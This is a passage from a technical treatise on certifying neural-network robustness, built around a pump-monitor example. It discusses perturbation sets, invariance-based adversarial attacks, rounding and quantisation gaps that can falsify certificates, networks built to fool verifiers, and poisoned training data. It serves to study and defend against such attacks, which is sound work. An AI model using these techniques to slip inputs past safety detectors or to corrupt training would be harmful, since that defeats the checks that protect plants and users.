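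Suppose a monitor raises the alarm when two standardised readings, plotted as a point (a, b), are more than 2 away from their average at (0, 0). A suitable score is a² + b² − 4. At (2, 3) the score is 9 and the slope has norm 7.21, and dividing the score by this norm gives a certified radius of 1.25. The true distance to the boundary is 1.61. On the normal side, the same division overestimates the distance. At (0.5, 0) the score is −3.75 and the slope has norm 1, which gives a distance of 3.75, although the alarm region begins only 1.5 away.

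A ReLU network is convex if all weights after the first layer are zero or positive. The neural pump monitor does not meet this condition, because it subtracts the output of its second unit. The condition also requires the normal region to be convex. If a healthy pump has a standardised temperature near −3 when idle and near 3 at full load, a monitor that met the condition would have to accept everything in between.

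To avoid this, Pfrommer and colleagues can first apply a fixed feature map to the readings, which adds each reading's absolute deviation from its average as an extra input. Idle and full load then both have an absolute deviation near 3, and the monitor can treat 0 as abnormal. The map can stretch L2 distances by a factor of up to √2, so the certified radius must be divided by √2. If the normal bands extend 1 unit on either side of −3 and 3, a temperature of 0 is 2 units from the nearest band and has a certified radius of 1.41.

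Engineers can enlarge the radii for alarms by adding a constant to the score. In the example without a feature map, adding 1 raises the radius at (2, 3) from 1.25 to 1.39, but the alarm now sounds at a distance of 1.73 from the average instead of 2. If the constant is large enough, no disturbance can silence the alarm, but the monitor also never reports "normal".

For images made from malware files, Pfrommer and colleagues computed certificates in 0.003 seconds per input, compared with 112 seconds for Gaussian smoothing. Their certified radii were especially large in the L1 norm and similar to those of other methods in the L2 and L-infinity norms. An L1 radius of r means that an attacker cannot hide the malware by changing up to r bytes, but they note that reordering a program's instructions can change more bytes than that.

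Convexity also made some classes hard to learn. The researchers show that a convex network could in theory separate all the cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training data, but their network classified only 73.4 percent of those images correctly without the feature map.

Engineers at a plant can apply such a certificate to readings recorded from failing pumps. For each reading that raises the alarm, the certificate gives the size of the sensor error that the alarm would withstand. A report of "normal" during operation has no certificate, so a sensor error of any size may have hidden a failure.

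## What a valid certificate leaves unproved

A valid robustness certificate does not prove that a classifier's outputs are correct. For example, a pump monitor that reports "normal" for every reading has no decision boundary, so no disturbance can change its output. Its robustness radius is infinite everywhere, which can be proved without a verifier, but it misses every failing pump.

Massena and colleagues, like Giraudon and colleagues, guard against this by giving a misclassified input a radius of zero. Certified accuracy likewise counts only correct answers. But if 99 percent of the test records come from healthy pumps, the monitor that always reports "normal" has a certified accuracy of 99 percent at every radius. Its certified accuracy on failing pumps is zero, which readers can see only if the tester reports each class separately.

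A wrong answer can even have a larger radius than a correct one. If a cracked impeller neither heats the bearing nor shakes it, the readings are (0, 0), and the original monitor reports "normal" with an L2 radius of 2. The correct alarm at (2, 3) has a radius of only 1.6. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aviation, rail and car engineers, lists seven main challenges. Robustness, specifiability (whether anyone can state what the system should do), and the quality and representativeness of the data are three separate items on that list.

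### Describing a fault instead of a ball

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the norm and the radius are part of the specification, and someone has to choose them. A small ball is enough for slight noise, but a drifting or stuck vibration sensor can put the pump's reading outside even the largest certifiable ball around (2, 3).

Engineers can instead describe the fault. Suppose the vibration sensor reports only a fraction k of the true 3.5 mm/s. The standardised reading is then 7k − 4 and the alarm score is 28k − 20, which is positive for every k above 0.714, so the alarm still sounds when the sensor loses 28 percent of the signal. That loss shifts the standardised reading by 1.96, well outside the ball, but the alarm still works because the fault moves the reading in only one direction, and the boundary is 2 away in that direction.

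A sensor that can stick at any value is harder to certify against. The pump monitor has no certificate against this fault, because a low enough vibration reading always silences the alarm. A proof is possible if the monitor uses the middle reading from three vibration sensors, because when one fails, the middle reading still lies between those of the two working sensors. If those two both read at least 2.8, the score is at least 7.2. The proof assumes that only one sensor fails at a time, but sensors that share a power supply can fail together.

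The Collins Aerospace competition benchmark, which Ladner and colleagues describe, is closer to this approach than to a uniform ball. Its networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft components from 400 to 800 input values, and its robustness checks change 2 to 16 of them by 5 to 40 percent. However, a sensor that sticks for the whole time window corrupts every value it contributes, which may be more than 16.

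### Rotation, camera motion and learned shifts

With cameras, the disturbance is often movement. Rotating a black-and-white drawing by a few degrees turns some black pixels white. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the smallest L-infinity ball around the original that contains the rotated drawing has a radius of 1. That ball contains every possible image, so no useful classifier is robust over it.

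Verifiers avoid this by treating the angle as the input. Each pixel of the rotated image blends neighbouring pixels of the original, so its value is a function of the angle. For a small range of angles, the software encloses this function between two straight lines. It checks the lines at sampled angles and uses a limit on the function's slope to ensure that the function also stays between them at the angles it didn't sample. An ordinary verifier then uses the lines to check the classifier. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, improve the lines and the slope limits and run the calculation on graphics processors. Their tool, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, covers rotation, scaling, shearing and translation.

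Moving the camera changes an image differently from rotating the image itself. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) gives a formula that links each pixel to the camera's position and direction. In its case study, a runway classifier was vulnerable to camera motion. A homography relates two views of a flat surface, such as a runway, so the formula fails for objects that stand up from the surface. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) allows several objects in the view to undergo several transformations.

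One competition benchmark for indoor scenes projects images from a dense three-dimensional scan of a room and gives the verifier the lowest and highest value each pixel takes as the camera moves. The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. A camera bolted to a running machine probably shakes much more than that. The certificate also depends on the scan, so it doesn't cover the room after someone moves a cabinet.

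Other changes, such as dirt on a lens, have no simple formula. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) describes using a generative network to define the perturbation set. The network takes the original image and a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and produces a changed image. The perturbation set contains every image the network can produce from that original with codes in a given ball. The verifier treats the generator and classifier as one long network and checks that the class is correct for every code in the ball. The 2026 competition included 72 checks of this kind, on handwritten digits with a learned shear.

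The engineer now has to trust the generator. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites a guarantee that, with high probability, an image changed by real conditions lies within a distance β of an image in the learned set. The size of β depends on how well the generator fits its training data. A verifier could account for this distance by also proving robustness within β of every generated image. But the guarantee does not apply if the training images showed dust and the plant has oil mist.

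### When the radius is too large

A certificate can also cover too large a region. Suppose pumps really do begin to fail at the line 3a + 4b = 10, and the maker trains a new monitor until a verifier certifies "normal" within an L2 radius of 1 around (1, 1). The true failure line is 0.6 from that point. A pump at (1.48, 1.64) is failing, but it is 0.8 from (1, 1), so the certificate guarantees that the monitor labels it "normal". *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the name "excessive invariance" for this failure, in which the true class changes but the classifier's answer stays the same.

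In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues turned the idea into an attack on certified networks. They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of 100 test images, a program found a similar training image of another digit, shifted and rotated it slightly to fit, and changed the test image's pixels to make it more like the training image. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70 percent of them agreed on a digit other than the original for 37 percent of the automated images and 88 percent of the handmade ones.

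The target network had a certified accuracy of 87 percent at this radius. As expected from the certificate, it gave the original label to 96 percent of the automated images, but it agreed with the human labels on only 63 percent. On the handmade images it agreed with them on 12 percent. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the proof was mathematically correct. The errors follow from what it proved, because the network must keep the original label everywhere inside a certified ball, even where people see a different digit.

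A radius of 0.4 is extreme, since changes of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. But even networks trained for changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did, and agreement fell further as networks were trained against larger changes. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to the tidiness of the data. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned, so the number of bright pixels helps to predict an 8, although it would hardly do so in ordinary handwriting. A network can rely on such a feature without losing test accuracy. A network trained on pump records could make the same mistake if the records contained few readings between clearly healthy and clearly failing.

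A better distance measure would solve the problem in principle, but it would have to place every input closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, since one could then classify any input by its nearest labelled neighbour.

Later work has refined these findings, but the conflict remains. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both kinds of error when a network trains on both kinds of example together, but not when it trains on one after the other. It also found that the program used to create the images in earlier work mislabelled some of them. The agreement figures above come from people, so they do not depend on those labels. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots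 in Vision Models* (2023) extends the finding to natural photographs, where adversarially trained networks stayed confident over large regions far beyond the radius used in training. For text, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) derives an upper limit on a sensible radius. If changing two critical words makes an unsafe request harmless, a detector should not be certified for more than one changed word.

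Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, estimate how much accuracy any classifier must give up to be certifiably robust. If a healthy and a failing pump have readings 0.6 apart, no monitor can be certified correct on both at a radius of 0.4, because some readings lie within 0.4 of both. Zhang and Sun estimate how much the classes overlap when each input is expanded to include every point within the radius. For CIFAR-10, they calculate a ceiling of 67.49 percent on certified accuracy, and the best result they cite is 62.84 percent. The ceiling falls as the radius grows, and it is only as reliable as the estimated class distributions, because the true distributions are not known exactly.

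If the maker chose the radius of 1 because the sensors can err by that much, the overlap means that the reading (1.48, 1.64) could come from a failing pump with accurate sensors or from a healthy pump at (1, 1) with inaccurate ones. No classifier can distinguish the two from this reading, whatever radius the maker chooses. Distinguishing them requires a better sensor or a third measurement.

### Certified points and the space between them

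Even perfectly chosen balls cover only the neighbourhoods of the certified inputs. If each input is scaled to run from 0 to 1, an L-infinity ball with a radius of 0.05 is 0.1 wide, so ten balls cover one input's range and 10ᵈ cover the whole cube for d inputs. Five inputs need 100,000 balls, and 52 inputs, not an unusual number for a chemical process, need 10⁵². At a million certificates a second, covering the cube would take a tenth of a second for five inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ years for 52. L2 balls of the same radius have less volume, so 52 inputs would need more than 10⁸¹ of them.

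This count applies to small balls of fixed size. A verifier that proves a property over a large operating region at once, as in the ACAS Xu checks, does not have to cover the region with balls.

The usual reply is that real data occupy very little of the cube. Physical laws link a plant's sensor readings. If 52 readings depend mainly on five quantities, such as load and ambient temperature, the number of balls may be closer to 10⁵ than to 10⁵². Measurements on images support the premise. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the CIFAR-10 photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, although each has 3,072 colour values.

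But they also found that the set of images an ordinary network assigns to one class with more than 90 percent confidence extends in about 3,060 dimensions. Much of this set looks like noise to people. The network therefore gives confident answers almost everywhere, including in regions where no training data constrained it. Sensor faults produce inputs in these regions. For example, two flow meters on the same pipe agree in every record of healthy operation, so when one of them sticks, the monitor receives a combination of readings that was not in its training data.

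Rare plant states are a harder test of the reply, because they are real data that the records may not contain. If a cooling failure happens once in ten years on average, a year of records has about a 10 percent chance of including one. When the records don't include one, the small region of "real data" estimated from them leaves out the state the plant bought the monitor for.

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove by construction that two models can behave identically on all certification data but differ in how they use one input that is always zero there. For the pump, that input could be a leak detector with a signal c, which is 0 in every record and 1 during a leak. One monitor uses the score 3a + 4b − 10, and the other uses 3a + 4b − 10 − 20c. Accuracy and every other measure computed from recorded predictions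 are the same for both. During a leak at a = 2 and b = 3, the first monitor scores 8 and raises the alarm, while the second scores −12 and does not.

A robustness certificate can detect the difference between the two monitors, because the ball it covers extends beyond the recorded data. Shakhovska and colleagues go too far in counting certificates among the measures that miss this difference. At (2, 3) with c = 0, the first monitor's L2 radius is 1.6 and the second's is 8/20.6, or 0.39, so comparing the radii would expose the second monitor. But both pass if the assessor only requires a radius of 0.3. Shakhovska and colleagues recommend examining how strongly the model responds to each input, which would reveal the weight of −20 immediately.

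### Robustness for every input at once

Certifying individual points does not cover the whole input space, so several researchers have tried to define robustness for the entire space. No useful classifier can meet the obvious definition, which requires any two inputs within a distance ε of each other to have the same class. Engineers can connect a healthy reading to a failing one through a chain of readings, each less than ε from the next, and the class has to change somewhere along the chain.

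In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) exempt inputs near the boundary by using the classifier's confidence, the probability it computes for its chosen class. In the asymmetric version, if the confidence at an input is above a threshold τ, every input within ε of it must have the same class. The more lenient symmetric version requires two inputs within ε of each other to have the same class only if the confidence is above τ at both.

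The original pump monitor's confidence exceeds τ when its score is more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)) from zero, which is 2.2 for τ = 0.9. If every reading can change by up to ε, the score can change by up to 7ε, so the asymmetric version holds for ε up to 2.2/7 = 0.31. The symmetric version holds for ε up to 0.63, because the score would have to move from 2.2 to −2.2. The plant must then decide what to do with scores between −2.2 and 2.2, for example by sending them to an operator.

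A proof has to follow two inputs through the network together, because bounding each one separately ignores how close they are. For the neural pump monitor with readings between −3 and 3, separate interval bounds put the margin between −6 and 6, which would allow the margins of two neighbouring readings to differ by 12. Athavale and colleagues also track the difference between the two inputs' values through the network. If two readings are within ε, the input of each ReLU differs by at most 2ε, and so does its output, which limits the difference in the margin to 4ε.

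Their tool handled a network with 500 ReLUs that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values, each scaled to run from −1 to 1. At ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.6, it proved the asymmetric property for the entire input space in 1.4 seconds. Covering that space with balls of the same radius would take 10¹⁶⁸³ of them. An earlier tool had managed only about 15 ReLUs. At ε = 0.01 the results were less complete:

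| Confidence threshold τ | Asymmetric property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | out of memory | refuted |
| 0.7 | out of memory | timeout |
| 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| 0.9 | timeout | proved |
| 0.99 | proved | proved |

Because the asymmetric property is stricter, the counterexample in the first row refutes it too. A radius of 0.01 is half a percent of each sensor's range, far smaller than many of the faults that Windmann and colleagues list. The developers had also trained this network in a way that makes verification easier. A proof for an ACAS Xu network, over only part of its input space, took almost two hours at ε = 0.001 and τ = 0.7.

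*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from control engineering that does not depend on the classifier's confidence. It requires that the output change by at most δ whenever the inputs change by at most ε, anywhere in a given box. This suits controllers such as adaptive cruise control, which should act similarly in similar situations. For a classifier, if no class score changes by more than δ, the class cannot change wherever the top score leads every other score by more than 2δ. The paper tests its verification method on 817 problems. The method splits cases by the sign of the difference between two runs of the network. It is sound but incomplete, so any property it proves is true, but it may fail to prove some true properties.

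Developers can also use Lipschitz networks to check each reading as it arrives, instead of covering the input space in advance. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes "globally robust" networks, which come with a function that marks an output as certified or not. Rare plant states then get the same check as ordinary ones, but the check still tests only whether the answer is stable.

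A monitor that always reports "normal" with full confidence satisfies all these definitions. Ruling it out requires specifying the correct answer throughout the input space. One competition benchmark provides such a specification for control tasks with two to six state variables. A neural network classifies some states as safe, and the verifier must prove for the entire state space that these states respect the system's limits and that the system, once in this set of states, never leaves it. The networks contain a model of how the system moves, so the proof does not cover a worn valve that responds more slowly than modelled.

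## Whether the certificate holds for the model that runs

Most of the proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic. The network running in a plant rounds its results, and its maker may have compressed or retrained it after the certificate was computed.

### Rounding and the order of additions

Many networks run in single precision (float32), a number format that keeps 24 significant binary digits. Double precision (float64) keeps 53. Between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵, single precision can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ in single precision therefore gives 2²⁴ again, and then subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. In double precision, the same calculation gives 1.

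The order of the steps also affects the result. If the computer first subtracts 2²⁴ from itself and then adds 1, it gets 1 in single precision too. A unit in a network may add up thousands of products, and the order depends on the processor, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Two computers can therefore calculate different scores from the same weights and readings.

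For the original pump monitor, 3a + 4b − 10, the rounding errors near the boundary add up to less than a millionth. A certificate for an L2 radius of 1.5 at (2, 3) guarantees an exact score of at least 0.5, so rounding cannot silence the alarm. A certificate for a radius of 1.59999999 guarantees only 0.00000005, which is small enough that rounding could silence the alarm.

Rounding can also affect the verifier's own arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists verifiers that assume exact arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations. One of them is alpha-beta-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition.

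Szász (2026) warns in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* that an attacker can exploit this assumption. In 2025 Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on networks designed to behave differently in different computing environments. None covered every deployment setting tested. The team has since built a verifier that accounts for the order of additions, but is still preparing the paper.

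### False certificates

Certificates based on a Lipschitz constant may be safer, because the constant usually overstates how fast the margin can fall. Murray used the formally verified certifier by Tobler and colleagues to test whether this overestimate is large enough to absorb rounding errors. That certifier calculates in exact fractions, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network.

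For each of three float32 image classifiers, Murray used DeepFool to cross the decision boundary from a test image, then bisected the line back towards the image. Close to the boundary, Murray found pairs of inputs that the network classified differently although the certifier had guaranteed the same class. Murray stopped after 30 pairs per classifier, with radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any disturbance of practical interest. When the same networks ran in a 16-bit format, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

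At the standard radii of 0.14 to 0.3, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit brightness values found no counterexample to any test image's certificate. The search could have missed some, but the rounding errors in these networks were tiny and most certificates had more margin than they needed.

Murray then altered the networks so that their rounding errors grew about a millionfold. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. This time the search refuted 24 of those certificates at the standard radius. For the other two classifiers it refuted 204 and 370 certificates, or 2.5 and 7.9 percent. A plant that buys a network therefore cannot tell from the network's accuracy, or from a certificate in exact arithmetic, whether its rounding errors are small.

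### A separate limit on rounding error

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem. Rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no constant limits the change per unit of distance. Murray keeps the constant L of the exact network and subtracts the rounding errors separately. A certificate for radius ε requires

g − Lε − (E₀ + E₁) > 0,

where g is the margin that the computer calculates at the input, E₀ limits the rounding error in that margin, and E₁ limits the rounding error at every input in the ball. Subtracting E₀ gives a lower limit on the exact margin at the original input. Subtracting Lε extends this limit to the exact margin anywhere in the ball, and subtracting E₁ turns it into a limit on the margin that the computer would calculate there.

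Murray computes the limits layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by slightly more than its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The limits hold regardless of the order in which the additions are done. The method also checks that no number can grow too large for the format.

The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray could certify, whether or not the network classified them correctly. For the last column, Murray also ran the network in double precision and measured its float32 error at each input, which allows tighter limits.

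| Data | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | With rounding limits | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |
| HIGGS particle data, 28 values | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
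| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

The CIFAR-10 network lost 27 percentage points, but the 62-class character network, which has the same architecture, lost about one. The difference comes from the inputs, because rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, while the term Lε grows with the radius. Murray divides the greatest input length in the ball by the radius and finds an average ratio of 207 for CIFAR-10 and 35 for the characters. For the pump at (2, 3) with a radius of 1.5, the ratio is 3.4, so a monitor with a few standardised sensors should lose very little.

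Certifying an input took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. Murray compared the method with ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding. ERAN kept only 1 to 70 percent of its certified accuracy on four of five image classifiers, even in a version that undercounted float32 errors. Murray's method with measurements kept at least 77 percent on all five. But it certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, and it does not yet cover special-purpose chips that depart from the standard rounding rules.

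Some networks are simple enough to avoid rounding errors altogether. *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition for this. The terms in a unit's sum must all be whole multiples of the same power of two, such as 1/128, and their absolute values must add up to at most 2²⁴ times that power. Single precision then computes the sum exactly, whatever order the terms are added in.

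The original pump monitor meets the condition if its converter rounds readings to the nearest 1/128 and limits them to between −8 and 8. The terms then add up to at most 3 × 1,024 + 4 × 1,024 + 10 × 128 = 8,448 steps. The guarantee no longer holds if the software switches to 16-bit numbers or uses certain fast matrix multiplication methods. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied this condition to 15 networks whose weights a language model had written, and used an error limit where the condition failed. They proved 12 exact on every input in a stated range. Trained weights usually have too many digits to meet the condition.

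### Counterexamples close to the boundary

Rounding also makes it hard to judge whether a verifier has found a real counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the organisers of the 2025 verification competition allowed a tolerance of a millionth in one of their scorings because a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware.

A tolerance can make two opposite answers count as correct. Suppose the property is that the pump's alarm score stays positive, and the lowest score in the region is 0.00005. One verifier correctly proves the property. Another submits the input with the lowest score as a counterexample, and a judge who allows an error of 0.0001 accepts it.

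Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers changed the rule for 2026. The submitted input must lie exactly inside the perturbation set, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of one software library. The counterexample earns full points if the output violates the property exactly or misses a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, but it counts as evidence against verifiers that reported a proof only if the violation is exact. In the pump example, both verifiers would receive 10 points.

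This is a reasonable way to score a contest, but engineers at a plant need one answer. They could require proof that the score stays above a small value larger than the rounding error, such as 0.001. The right value depends on the scale of the network's scores.

### Compression to fewer bits

Small industrial computers often run quantised networks, whose weights and intermediate values have only about 8 bits each. In *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025) distinguish rounding errors, which occur when a value moves to the nearest available level, from clipping errors, which occur when a value beyond the highest or lowest level moves to that level.

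Suppose the pump monitor stores readings between −4 and 4 in 8 bits. The 256 levels are 0.031 apart, so rounding changes a reading by at most 0.016 and the score by at most 7 × 0.016 = 0.11. The L-infinity radius at (2, 3) falls only from 1.14 to about 1.13. With 4 bits, the score could change by up to 1.87. Clipping, which replaces a reading outside the range with the nearest limit, can do more harm. A cool bearing with violent vibration, at (−2.5, 5), has a score of 2.5 and should raise the alarm. The computer stores the vibration as 4, which lowers the score to −1.5, so the alarm doesn't sound. Adding bits without widening the range would not fix this.

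Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen calculate an upper limit on the quantised network's margin at inputs where the original and quantised networks disagree. When the margin in operation is above this limit, both networks must report the same class. For the pump with 4-bit readings and no clipping, the limit is 1.87, because a larger score cannot have changed sign.

The table compares measured agreement on test inputs with the share of those inputs for which the method guarantees agreement. Both networks have two hidden layers of 50 units. One recognises digits and the other predicts whether credit-card customers will default.

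| Bits | Digits: same class | Digits: guaranteed | Credit: same class | Credit: guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.66% | 13.95% | 99.82% | 80.75% |
| 12 | 99.91% | 90.98% | 99.99% | 99.04% |
| 16 | 99.99% | 99.42% | 100% | 99.90% |

The 8-bit digit network almost always agreed with the original, but the method could guarantee agreement for only one image in seven. Quantised networks are hard to analyse because an 8-bit ReLU has up to 256 linear pieces instead of two. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that, for floating-point formats with a fixed exponent width, a verifier needs only a moderate amount of memory, but it could still take exponential time.

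When the margin is too small for a guarantee, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen run the network again with 12 bits, then 16, and finally in its original format. The combined system always gives the same class as the original network, and its multiplications take less than a quarter of the computation on average. The analysis assumes that the original network computes exactly, so its float32 rounding error still needs a separate limit.

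Small disagreements matter more when each decision affects the next input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen trained small networks to imitate the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system and simulated 10,000 encounters. In one encounter, the 4-bit networks brought the two aircraft within 500 feet of each other, while the 12-bit and 16-bit networks followed the original path. Over all encounters, the average deviation from the original path was about 15 times smaller with 16 bits than with 8, and the fallback to more bits reduced it to zero.

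Kushner, McCleeary and Brain (2026), in *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap*, also found that quantisation errors are rare and hard to predict, but significant. To compare two numbers, their software calculates the leading digits first and adds more only until the larger one is clear. In an example network, the first 8-bit block settled 92 percent of almost nine million comparisons. The method is slow in software, so they are designing hardware for it. They also plan to triplicate the most important bits, because radiation or an attacker can flip a bit in the memory of a correctly verified network.

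Engineers can sometimes keep the old proof after compressing a network. *Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (2023) calculates an upper limit on the difference between the outputs of the original and compressed networks over a set of inputs. The neural pump monitor has a proven margin of at least 0.6 when each reading may be wrong by up to 0.7. If compression changes the margin by at most 0.2 for all readings within that error range, at least 0.4 remains and the alarm is still certain to sound.

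Other papers build the check into the compression. *CEG4N* (2022) alternates between compressing a network and checking whether it is equivalent to the original, and uses each counterexample to guide the next attempt. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) looks for the lowest precision that keeps the top class unchanged, even if the scores change.

### New random seeds and new data

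Training usually starts from random weights and processes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines both. If the maker retrains the pump monitor with a new seed, the result is a different function, and the old certificate does not apply to it.

Suppose the first seed gives the score 3a + 4b − 10 and the second gives 4a + 3b − 9.5. At (2, 3) both monitors raise the alarm, with radii of 1.6 and 1.5, so the boundary seems to have moved by only 0.1. But at (0, 2.8), where the bearing has an average temperature and vibrates strongly, the scores are 1.2 and −1.1, so only the first monitor raises the alarm. A maker would have to train with several seeds and compare the monitors at many readings, including unusual ones, to measure how far the boundary moves.

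Comparing two models on recorded readings may still not reveal a difference between them. In the earlier example of a leak detector, the signal c was 0 in every record. A training step changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so without weight decay the weight of c stays at its random starting value. Suppose this is 0.5 with one seed and −0.5 with another, and the rest of the score is the original 3a + 4b − 10. At (1.3, 1.6) without a leak, both scores are 0.3. During a leak they are 0.8 and −0.2, so whether the alarm sounds depends on the seed. The two monitors also have the same radius at the recorded reading, because the sign of a weight does not affect the norm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a network cannot learn how to use an input that was never active from more training data of the same kind.

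Retraining on new data is meant to move the boundary. Suppose the maker retrains the original monitor for the bearing that runs 5 °C hotter, and the boundary moves from 3a + 4b = 10 to 3a + 4b = 13. The score at (2, 3) falls to 5 and the radius to 1. The old monitor's certificate for a radius of 1.5 does not hold for the new monitor, which reports "normal" at (1.16, 1.88), a distance of 1.4 from (2, 3).

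The same can happen without any change to the weights. If the maker raises the average temperature used for standardising from 60 to 65 °C, a bearing at 70 °C has a standardised temperature of 1 instead of 2. At 3.5 mm/s the score again falls from 8 to 5.

### Reusing an old proof

Engineers may not have to verify a network from scratch after a small update. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) proposes verifying a network whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. The proof then covers every network with weights inside those intervals.

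Take the original pump monitor at (2, 3) with errors of up to 0.7 in each reading, so that a is at least 1.3 and b at least 2.3. Let each weight change by up to 0.5 and the constant by up to 1. The lowest possible score is

2.5 × 1.3 + 3.5 × 2.3 − 11 = 0.3,

so the alarm sounds for every monitor in this range. An update to 2.8a + 4.1b − 10.4 needs no new proof. The update for the hotter bearing lies outside the range, because its constant changed by 3. Its lowest score in this region is 0.1, so it too would raise the alarm, but the engineers need a new calculation to know that. Wider intervals cover more updates but make the bounds weaker, and the proof may then fail.

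If only the last layer has changed, the verifier can keep its results for the earlier layers. For larger changes, *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the old proof's division into cases, if the architecture is the same. Suppose an update changes the neural pump monitor's margin to ReLU(x + y) − ReLU(1.1x − y). The old proof split on whether the second unit was active, so the verifier tries that split first. With errors of up to 0.7 in each input at (1, 1), the margin is at least 0.6 if the unit is inactive and at least 0.43 if it is active. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. The verifier recalculates every bound, so reusing the old split saves time without affecting soundness.

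The table lists which changes require a new certificate.

| Change | New certificate needed? |
|---|---|
| Different computer or library, same weights and number format | No, if the rounding limits cover its arithmetic and any order of additions |
| Fewer bits | Yes, unless the proven margin exceeds a proven limit on how much it can change |
| Update with all weights inside verified intervals | No |
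| New last layer only | Yes, but results for the earlier layers can stay |
| New seed, or larger update with new data | Yes |
| New averages or standard deviations for the sensors | Yes |

Recertifying a smoothed classifier requires drawing new noisy copies of the input, because the old votes came from the old base classifier. A monitor that keeps learning in operation would need a check after every update, even where the law permits such updates.

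### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training records can move the boundary before anyone computes a certificate. The certificate for the finished monitor is then valid, but it may guarantee the answer the attacker wanted.

Certificates against poisoning bound how much altered training records can change the result of training. One approach divides the records into separate groups, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Suppose 50 classifiers trained this way monitor a pump, and for one reading 35 vote "alarm" and 15 vote "normal". Because each record belongs to only one group, altering it can change at most one vote. Nine altered records would leave at least 26 votes for "alarm", however large the alterations, but ten could produce a tie.

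*Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2025) describes three other approaches. The first adds noise to the training data, much as in randomized smoothing. The second uses differential privacy, which limits the influence of any single record but may require enough noise to reduce accuracy. The third derives limits for particular types of model, usually assuming a known number of altered records.

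Taheri and colleagues instead certify a radius for the training inputs. If no input moves by more than this radius, test accuracy should fall by no more than a chosen amount, however many records the attacker alters. They treat training as a path through the space of possible weights and train a second network to separate safe paths from those that lose too much accuracy. They fit this network to a finite number of poisoned training runs, so they can guarantee only that, with a stated confidence, the conditions fail on at most a small share of further runs. This protects less well against an attacker who looks for the exceptions than against accidental errors similar to the sampled ones. The method also covers only altered readings, not false labels, such as a failing pump's record labelled "normal".

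If 1 percent of the test records come from failing pumps, an attacker could make the monitor miss all of them and stay within the limits of a certificate that allows overall accuracy to fall by one percentage point.

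## From certified inputs to a failure rate

To use certificates for single readings to work out the rate at which the pump monitor misses failing pumps, engineers also need to know how often each kind of reading occurs and how the monitor performs on readings without a certificate.

### Why safety engineers ask for a rate

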